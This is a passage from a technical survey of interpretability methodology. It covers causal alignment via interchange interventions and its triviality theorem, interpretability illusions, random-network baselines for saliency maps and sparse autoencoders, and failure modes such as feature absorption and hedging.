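4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activations. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more likely, leaving the network's weights alone.
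6. After many repetitions, measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

Any rotation that produces the right outputs scores well in step 5, even if the chosen coordinates don't carry the variable when the network runs normally.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers allow every invertible map, and not only rotations, the test can't fail, given five assumptions:

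- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer (injectivity).
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Then, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a set of maps, one per layer, that make every interchange intervention give the predicted output.

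The two-bit network has only four inputs, so we can build such a map by hand. Its hidden layer is $h = (a, b)$, and it outputs 1 if the first unit exceeds ½. We match the network to the alternative description from earlier, which first computes whether the bits differ ($V$) and then outputs 1 if exactly one of $V$ and $b$ is 1.

Number the inputs from 1 to 4, and let the map send the activation for input $k$ to the new coordinates $(k, k)$. The first coordinate stands for $V$ and the second is the spare one. Swapping the first coordinate from source $j$ into base $k$ gives $(j, k)$, which records both inputs. If the two inputs differ, no ordinary run ever produces these coordinates, so we can choose freely which activation they stand for. These are the outputs that the algorithm predicts:

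| Base | Source (0, 0), $V=0$ | Source (0, 1), $V=1$ | Source (1, 0), $V=1$ | Source (1, 1), $V=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, where base and source are the same, shows the network's ordinary outputs. The other twelve cells contain six 1s and six 0s. We assign the 1s to unused activations whose first unit exceeds ½, such as (2, 1) through (2, 6), and the 0s to (−1, 1) through (−1, 6). The network now gives the predicted output after every swap, so IIA is 100%.

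This map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a region of activations for each output. For a different algorithm, we would fill in the table differently and assign the activations to match.

The map can identify the inputs because the model is injective, as even untrained transformers almost surely are. Because the inputs are countable, ordinary runs leave some activations in each region unused. The general proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinate to carry information forward.

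The assumption that the network solves the task matters only when an input is swapped with itself. For swaps between different inputs, the same construction would work even in a network that can't do the task, as long as it can produce each output.

### Alignments with untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, beginning with the hierarchical equality task. Each item was a vector of four random numbers, and the network was an MLP with three layers of 16 units, which learned the task almost perfectly. With rotations as the maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially at the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. An analyst who used only rotations might conclude that the MLP no longer kept the two comparisons separate at the third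 layer.

The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Their second task was indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave the milk to", a language model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order Ann, Bob, Bob or Ann, Bob, Ann. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them, more accurately before training than after.

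The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA both before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. One interpretation is that the map has to supply less of the solution as the network learns the task. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the solution.

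Every map failed on another algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first item into a variable and does all the comparing afterwards. IIA stayed at about 50%. The nonlinear map exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but couldn't get past 55% when there were 1,280,000. It seems to have lacked the capacity for a look-up table that large.

The trained network had also made some inputs harder to tell apart. It kept all the inputs distinct, but the closest pairs of activations in the first layer were about 20 times closer together when the inputs agreed on both comparisons than when they didn't. A map of limited size may be unable to separate two activations even though injectivity guarantees that they differ.

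### Testing the maps on new inputs

The look-up table in the proof has no entries for new inputs, yet the learned maps did well on test examples that were not in their training data. Sutter and colleagues do not settle why, but one of their experiments explains part of it. In the main test on language models, the new sentences reused names from the training data. When they trained and tested the maps on different names, even complex maps failed on the random network, while on the trained network nonlinear maps still reached 100% and rotations did reasonably well. The maps for the random network had apparently depended on particular names, much as a probe can depend on particular words.

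Familiar names can't explain the result for hierarchical equality, where every input is a fresh set of random numbers. The map probably compares the vectors itself. A random network preserves its input, so the map, a reversible network trained on a million examples, can plausibly learn to detect whether two vectors match. It then only has to move the activation into a region that gives the right output. A nonlinear probe that computes a property itself generalizes for the same reason. Good results on new inputs of the same kind are therefore evidence against memorization, but the tool may still be doing the computation.

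### Is it arbitrary to restrict the map?

A rotation has far less freedom than a reversible network, so restricting the map to rotations makes the test much harder to pass. Sutter and colleagues checked whether this helps in a case where they knew the right answer. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ record whether each of three pairs matches. These two formulas always agree:

$$(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R) \qquad\qquad Q \wedge (P \vee R)$$

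An algorithm based on the left-hand formula has the variables $P \wedge Q$ and $Q \wedge R$, while one based on the right-hand formula has $Q$ and $P \vee R$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the left-hand algorithm and another to use the right-hand one. At the layer where training had placed the variables, rotations gave perfect IIA for the algorithm each network used. The other algorithm scored about 75% on the left-hand network and 65% on the right-hand one. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same on each network.

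This is good evidence that restricted maps can distinguish between algorithms. But the training had deliberately put each variable in its own set of neurons, so a rotation was bound to recover it. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position, so a rotation can't separate the two.

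Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly and uses in its computation. This is some reason to prefer rotations for language models, although most searches have used linear methods, which would probably miss such a variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have independent reasons to expect linear features. Researchers without such reasons have to trade accuracy against complexity, as with probes.

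### Does the network implement the algorithm?

Philosophers were debating a similar problem before the current methods existed. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made "triviality arguments" against simple theories of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. They argued that if this requires only some mapping from the system's states to the program's, almost any system qualifies. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument because its mappings meet a causal requirement of this kind.

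They accept the conclusion for the minimal sense of "implements" described earlier. Anyone with the map could set the algorithm's variables inside the network and get the predicted outputs, and it is hard to expect more from an explanation of one fixed behaviour of one network. But a contrived map doesn't help predict new behaviour. The map for the two-bit network, for instance, gives no prediction for an input outside its table.

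Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. The experiment with new names is the same kind of test, and its results did differ between the trained network and the random one.

They also state that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first item but not of most of the others, so the difficulty of learning contrived maps is a weak defence against the theorem.

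A later paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), separates two claims that a high IIA can seem to support. The first is that a network and an algorithm agree under corresponding interventions, and the second is that each of the algorithm's variables is represented in a particular part of the network. Even exact agreement doesn't establish the second claim, because the agreement can still hold after the network is redescribed through an invertible change of coordinates. To locate the variables, a researcher also has to match each one to its own part of the network.

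### Dormant pathways

Even with a linear map, an intervention can produce the right outputs without directly controlling the feature of interest. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues describe interventions that do this by activating a parallel pathway, which they call an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a network stores one bit, $x$, in three hidden units as $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the third alone determines the output. Take a base run with $x = 0$ and a source run with $x = 1$, and replace only the base activation's component along (1, 1, 0) with the source's. The base activation changes from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 1, as if $x$ were 1. With the runs reversed, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 1), and the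 output becomes 0. The swapped component gets its information about $x$ from the first unit and changes the output through the second, which is normally inactive. IIA is 100%, although the swap never touches the third unit, which normally carries $x$ to the output.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causality is defined. In this example, the diagonal direction is a cause in the sense that changing it has the predicted effect. But when the network runs normally, its output varies only because of the third unit.

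The swap gives the second unit values of ½ and −½, which is a warning sign because the unit never has these values in ordinary runs. The look-up table for the two-bit network also relied on activations that no input produces. But in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, every swap produces an activation that some ordinary input would also produce. Checking for such activations isn't conclusive, because a legitimate swap in a large network may also create an unfamiliar combination. The risk of a misleading result is greater with DAS than with edits along the directions of a frozen SAE, since DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted outputs.

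*Parasite Features* (2026) works out conditions under which linear alignment maps find a "parasite feature", which links causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesized variable. Its experiments found such features with some kinds of linear map. In a grammatical agreement task, a map more flexible than a rotation could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more expressivity. The paper therefore recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the pathways they find are parasitic.

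## Sparse dictionaries trained on random networks

A control task scrambles a probe's labels, but an SAE has no labels to scramble, because it learns to rebuild the activations themselves. To find out how much of a dictionary comes from the network, researchers have to make something else random. They have three options:

- They can scramble the labels of a later evaluation, such as a search for the latent that best matches some concept. Large dictionaries make lucky matches likely. If every latent fired at random on half of all sentences, the chance that one of them matched the labels of 16 sentences perfectly would be 1 in 65,536. A dictionary of 131,072 latents would contain about two such matches. Scrambled labels show how good a match to expect from luck, but not whether the network learned the concept.
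- They can make the network random. The SAE can then find only structure that comes from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE itself. A result that looks the same on a trained network isn't evidence that the network learned anything.
- They can make part of the SAE random by freezing its encoder or decoder, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This shows how much a good score depends on training that part.

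*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such null comparisons as statistical tests. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many random networks, then compares their scores. If the trained network were no different from 19 random networks, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19. The paper also suggests milder kinds of randomness, such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained network.

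### Saliency maps

The random-network test became well known through research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some of these maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which depends only on the image.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps from the same architecture after its weights were randomized. One test randomized the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output layer down. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation did not change, even when no trained weights remained, while simple gradient maps did. With two other methods, a bird in the image was still recognizable in the maps after several steps, although their correlation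 with the original maps was about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the decision.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled image labels, which forces the networks to memorize. The equivalent for a language model might be training on shuffled text, a stricter comparison than an untrained network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that similar maps from trained and random networks don't always mean the saliency method is at fault. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a network trained to recognize digits and a random network that preserves the image may both produce maps that highlight it, and both maps could be correct.

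To separate the two possibilities, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object for each network, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method's output should depend on the network, but their results show that the outcome of the test also depends on the data. They also suspect that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried passed the revised version.

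### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared these versions of each:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
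| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random | random |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | trained | random, except the output matrix |
| Control | new random noise each time a token occurs | trained |

In the re-randomized versions, the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace.

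For each version, they trained top-k SAEs on activations from several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once. They then picked 100 latents at random from each dictionary, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each one from examples of where it fires.

The auto-interpretability score came from a test called fuzzing. The Llama model received passages with some tokens marked, and used the latent's description to classify whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

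On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. On smaller models, such as the 70-million-parameter model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's, and much better than the control's. The re-randomized networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 version did, perhaps because their weights were similar in size to the trained network's.

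Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents on a 160-million-parameter model.

They suggest that scores rise with model size because larger dictionaries have more specific latents. The smallest model's dictionaries had about 33,000 latents and the largest model's about 262,000. But one of their tests counts against this explanation. On the billion-parameter model, they trained a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation, with four latents active at once. It captured much less of the activations, yet its auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of the network's state a dictionary describes.

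The control suggests that the score responds to token identity. A network with trained weights scored near chance when noise replaced the fixed token embeddings, while a network with only random weights scored well as long as each token always started from the same vector. However, noise is an unnatural input for a trained network and may disrupt everything it normally computes, which could also explain the near-chance score.

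Some of the latents support this explanation because they detect pieces of words regardless of what the words mean. One latent from layer 20 of a fully randomized network fired most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The Llama model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Another latent, from layer 28 of a network with trained embeddings, fired on "lat" in both "latimes" and "Dovlatov".

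### Token entropy

Since the auto-interpretability score didn't separate the networks, Heap and colleagues measured whether each latent fires on one token or many. They took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and added up its activity on each distinct token $t$. If $p_t$ is that token's share of the total, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero. Spreading the same activity evenly over more tokens raises the entropy.

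In the trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout, because its latents fired on all sorts of unrelated tokens. High entropy therefore isn't a sign of abstraction by itself, and the auto-interpretability score is still needed to rule out latents with no pattern at all. These are three latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model (the paper's example values all lie below 1, so it presumably rescales the entropy):

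| Latent | Entropy | Auto-interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 4: the word "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained, layer 16: numbers used as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Control, layer 0: no clear pattern | 0.562 | 0.497 |

In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to score worse. The trend was weaker in the trained network, which also had latents, like the one for numbers, that fire on many different tokens and still match their descriptions. An average over all latents hides this difference, because a latent for a single token is easy to describe and scores well in any network.

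Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary, and it can miss learned features. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Each of these latents would have an entropy near zero, even though telling "the" in a physics text from "the" in a mathematics text requires information about the surrounding words. Bricken and colleagues also found that a latent for a single token in a small dictionary often splits into several context-specific latents in a larger one.

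### The one-layer comparison

Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random network in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model, which preserves the individual weights but destroys their arrangement. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which auto-interpretability scores did separate trained from random networks. The results in the original paper's appendix are more mixed:

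| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting where a latent fires from its description | the random network had the higher median |
| Predicting which output tokens a latent makes more likely | median accuracy of 0.74 for the trained network, 0.5 (chance) for the random one |
| Human ratings | the trained network scored higher |

The first of these is the closest to fuzzing, and the random network scored higher on it, again because of latents that respond to single tokens. Some of the random network's latents fired on particular tokens, such as "span", "file" or "nature", and scored very well. The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and scored about as badly as ordinary polysemantic neurons. Among latents that didn't respond to a single token, those from the trained network scored higher.

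The two studies therefore agree more than the later paper suggests. In both, averaging over all latents hides the trained network's advantage, which appears once single-token latents are treated separately.

The human ratings also depend partly on what the network does with a latent. Of the 14 points a rater could award, 3 were for whether the latent's effects on the output fit its interpretation. Shuffling the weights makes those effects meaningless, so the random network lost these points automatically. The ratings aren't wrong, but they measured more than whether a person could tell where a latent fires.

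### Board games

Results from board games look much clearer. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Othello-GPT and a similar chess network, using activations from the sixth of each network's eight layers. Both networks receive only lists of moves, but the researchers know the full position in each game and can check the latents against it.

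They used two scores. Coverage takes each possible fact about the board, such as a white knight on f3, and finds the latent that detects it best. Board reconstruction first finds latents that are almost always right about some fact, with a precision of at least 95% on 1,000 games. It then tries to rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games from those latents alone. Both scores use F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected, and where 1 is perfect. These were the best results:

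| | SAE, random network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their SAEs found structure in the trained networks' own representation of the board. The SAEs still missed some of that structure, since linear probes did better on every metric.

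Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explains the difference from their own results. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so in language a sparse code can match meaningful concepts. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) need not be rare.

The choice of score may matter just as much. A latent that fires whenever the latest move is E3 would be easy to describe, so it would get a high auto-interpretability score. But it would contribute little to reconstructing the whole board, which depends on earlier moves and captures. Karvonen and colleagues found many such latents for surface properties even in the trained networks. If they had used fuzzing, their random networks might have done well too. Network size may also matter, because their networks were small, and in the Pythia experiments the gap was also larger for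 small models.

Board games resemble the tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed for saliency maps, because what the network should learn isn't directly visible in the input. The correct description of a trained network therefore differs from that of a random one. Ordinary text contains many easy patterns that belong in both descriptions.

### Does a random network have features?

One interpretation of the Pythia results is that auto-interpretability scores are too weak to detect learned features. Another is that random networks preserve sparse structure that already exists in text, and the SAE recovers it correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites the Pythia paper as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which fits the second interpretation, but the paper's current title fits the first because it attributes the results to the metrics.

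Heap and colleagues use toy models to show how a random network could preserve sparse structure. Suppose a list of features $z$, most of them close to zero, produces an input

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The features in $z$ are unchanged and still sparse, but they now lie along the columns of $WD$. An SAE trained on $Wx$ could therefore recover the same features in new directions, even if $W$ is random.

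A real network also has nonlinear steps, which may increase sparsity rather than just preserve it. When the researchers packed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random MLP, the outputs still formed separate arms, with fewer points between them than in the inputs, so the random network seemed to have sharpened the structure.

A larger experiment tested whether a random network could also create such structure. The data had 512 features represented in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. For comparison, the researchers generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained SAEs on both kinds of data, before and after passing them through a random two-layer MLP. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the 512 features almost perfectly from the original data.

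They couldn't check the outputs the same way because the outputs' true features are unknown, so they measured how sparse a dictionary could be while explaining a given share of the variation. Dictionaries for the structured data were much sparser than dictionaries for the noise before the MLP, but the difference was small after it. Apparently, the outputs of a random MLP can be described fairly sparsely whatever its input. The same method gave a similar result for GloVe word vectors, an older kind of word embedding. Both the vectors and the matching noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

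Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in language models. Sparsity created by the network could help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random networks well. It can't easily explain why the latents have understandable descriptions, because noise that an MLP has made sparse doesn't correspond to anything in the text. In the control, which passes noise through a trained network, the latents had no recognizable pattern and the reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth.

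Preservation can explain both results. Each position in a text holds one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the input is already extremely sparse. A random network gives each token its own direction, and each transformer layer adds its output to the activation, so that direction remains part of the sum in later layers. On this explanation, the latent for "Stark" correctly identifies a direction in the random network's activations.

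The two interpretations are therefore compatible. An SAE's features can accurately describe what the activations contain, even though a high auto-interpretability score is poor evidence that those features came from training. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report results for random networks and develop better measures of abstraction. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks.

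Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training made a difference, which is only one of the things "the model has this feature" can mean. The comparison also covers the dictionary as a whole, so a trained network's dictionary could score better on average than those of a hundred random networks and still consist mostly of latents that any network would provide.

A trained network may still use a latent even if a similar one appears in a random network. A language model needs the information that the current word is "black" to predict what comes next, even though a random network would preserve that information too. Bricken and colleagues tested directly whether their trained model used a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent fired, and setting the latent to zero made Arabic characters harder for the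 model to predict. The SAE was trained only on the MLP layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the model used them, so it couldn't have fitted the latent to produce that effect.

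## What a sparse dictionary adds by its own assumptions

Comparing trained networks with random ones shows what an SAE can find even when the network has learned nothing. To see what the SAE itself contributes, researchers can keep the activations fixed and vary the SAE. They can also generate synthetic activations from known features and check whether the SAE finds those features.

### Recovering known features

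In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did both. For the invented activations, they drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them at a time, with varying strengths. The superposition hypothesis is true of this data by construction. Each SAE had ideal settings, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. The researchers then checked how many features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

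They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations instead of for each one. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about two-thirds of the variation but recovered almost no features, with BatchTopK finding 3 out of 3,200.

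In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variation. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to an SAE's average reconstruction error.

A dictionary can therefore have an explained variance of 0.7 and still be almost entirely wrong. The recovery rates are harder to apply to language models because the features in the test are packed very tightly. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with a neighbour, so the SAE must separate features that overlap a lot.

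### Frozen dictionaries

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
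- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The third version came from observing that, in ordinary training, one SAE explained 80% of the variation after only 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its decoder directions had hardly moved by then.

The SAEs read activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and had 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. Sparse probing measures how well the best one or five latents predict a concept such as a review's sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between two inputs. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving everything else alone. These are the results for BatchTopK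 SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
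| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

The researchers also measured auto-interpretability on layer 12 of Gemma, this time as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on whole passages. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

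Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every metric. In their abstract, the baseline score for probing (0.69, against 0.72 for trained SAEs) comes from the frozen decoder, while the one for editing (0.73, against 0.72) comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The close results for reconstruction and interpretability also come from the soft-frozen decoder.

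A soft-frozen direction has more freedom than the name suggests. If $r$ is its random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$, training can move it to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This has a cosine of 0.8 with $r$, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with $u$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random start, and a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature reduces the error. The paper calculates that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that has a cosine of 0.6 with it.

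The learned parts of several latents can also add up. If ten active latents lean towards the same $u$ with equal strength, their learned parts have a combined length of 6, while their random parts, which point in unrelated directions, add up to only about $0.8\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$. Even a small lean seems to help. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with $u$, the SAE on layer 12 still explained 69% of the variation, compared with 43% for fixed, uniformly random directions.

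The fully frozen versions do clearly worse on reconstruction at every site, and on editing at layer 12 of Gemma. Editing scores are close at the other two sites, but this is weak evidence of a match because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama, one JumpReLU baseline collapsed and explained none of the variation, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

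Across both models and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.

At layer 12, the frozen decoder came close only on sparse probing. But probing depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and this baseline's encoder is trained. Its decoder isn't purely random either, because the researchers drew its directions to match the overall spread of real activations. The frozen encoder is a better test of how well random directions can do by chance. It scored 0.638 with one latent, perhaps because some of its 73,728 random directions happened to correlate with each concept.

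So a good score alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's features. Researchers also need to know what a handicapped SAE would score on the same metric. The experiments don't show that training the dictionary achieves nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

Another way to test a metric is to give it a dictionary known to be correct. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data to compare 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one and with deliberately damaged ones. A reliable metric should rank the perfect SAE first.

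### Absorption, hedging and the wrong L0

Reconstruction error would sometimes fail that test, because the training objective can favour wrong features over correct ones. This happens in several ways.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent already covers them. Suppose a network represents the word "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for "starts with L" and one for "lion". As with the diagonal latent in the two-bit network, the sparsity penalty favours a single "lion" latent that writes both directions. The "starts with L" latent then fires on other L words but not on "lion", so anyone who uses it to find words starting with L will miss "lion" with no indication why. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this with first-letter features in public SAEs for the Gemma models, and found more absorption in wider and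 sparser dictionaries.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features will merge features that tend to occur together, which they call hedging. For example, suppose feature A occurs in half of all inputs, feature B occurs in half of those, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points along A, the average squared error is 0.25. Tilting it 32 degrees towards B cuts the error to about 0.10, even though the latent now adds some of B when B is absent.

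A low L0 has a similar effect even when the dictionary is large enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of them active at a time, in *Sparse but Wrong*. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features together. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

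They also started an SAE at the correct solution for a smaller problem and set its L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2. Training moved it away from the correct features. Each latent picked up a positive amount of another feature when the two features tended to occur together, and a negative amount when they tended to exclude each other. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, because the two topics rarely appear together.

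An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents remain correct, and the problem is easier to fix than when L0 is too low. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and ended at the true value of 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

For real models, nobody knows the true L0, or whether there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, because mixing features makes the directions more alike. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best at roughly the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The evidence is suggestive, but the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range in Gemma. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single value that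 suits them all. The right L0 also isn't enough, since three of the SAEs Korznikov and colleagues trained had it and still failed.

### When activations can't settle the question

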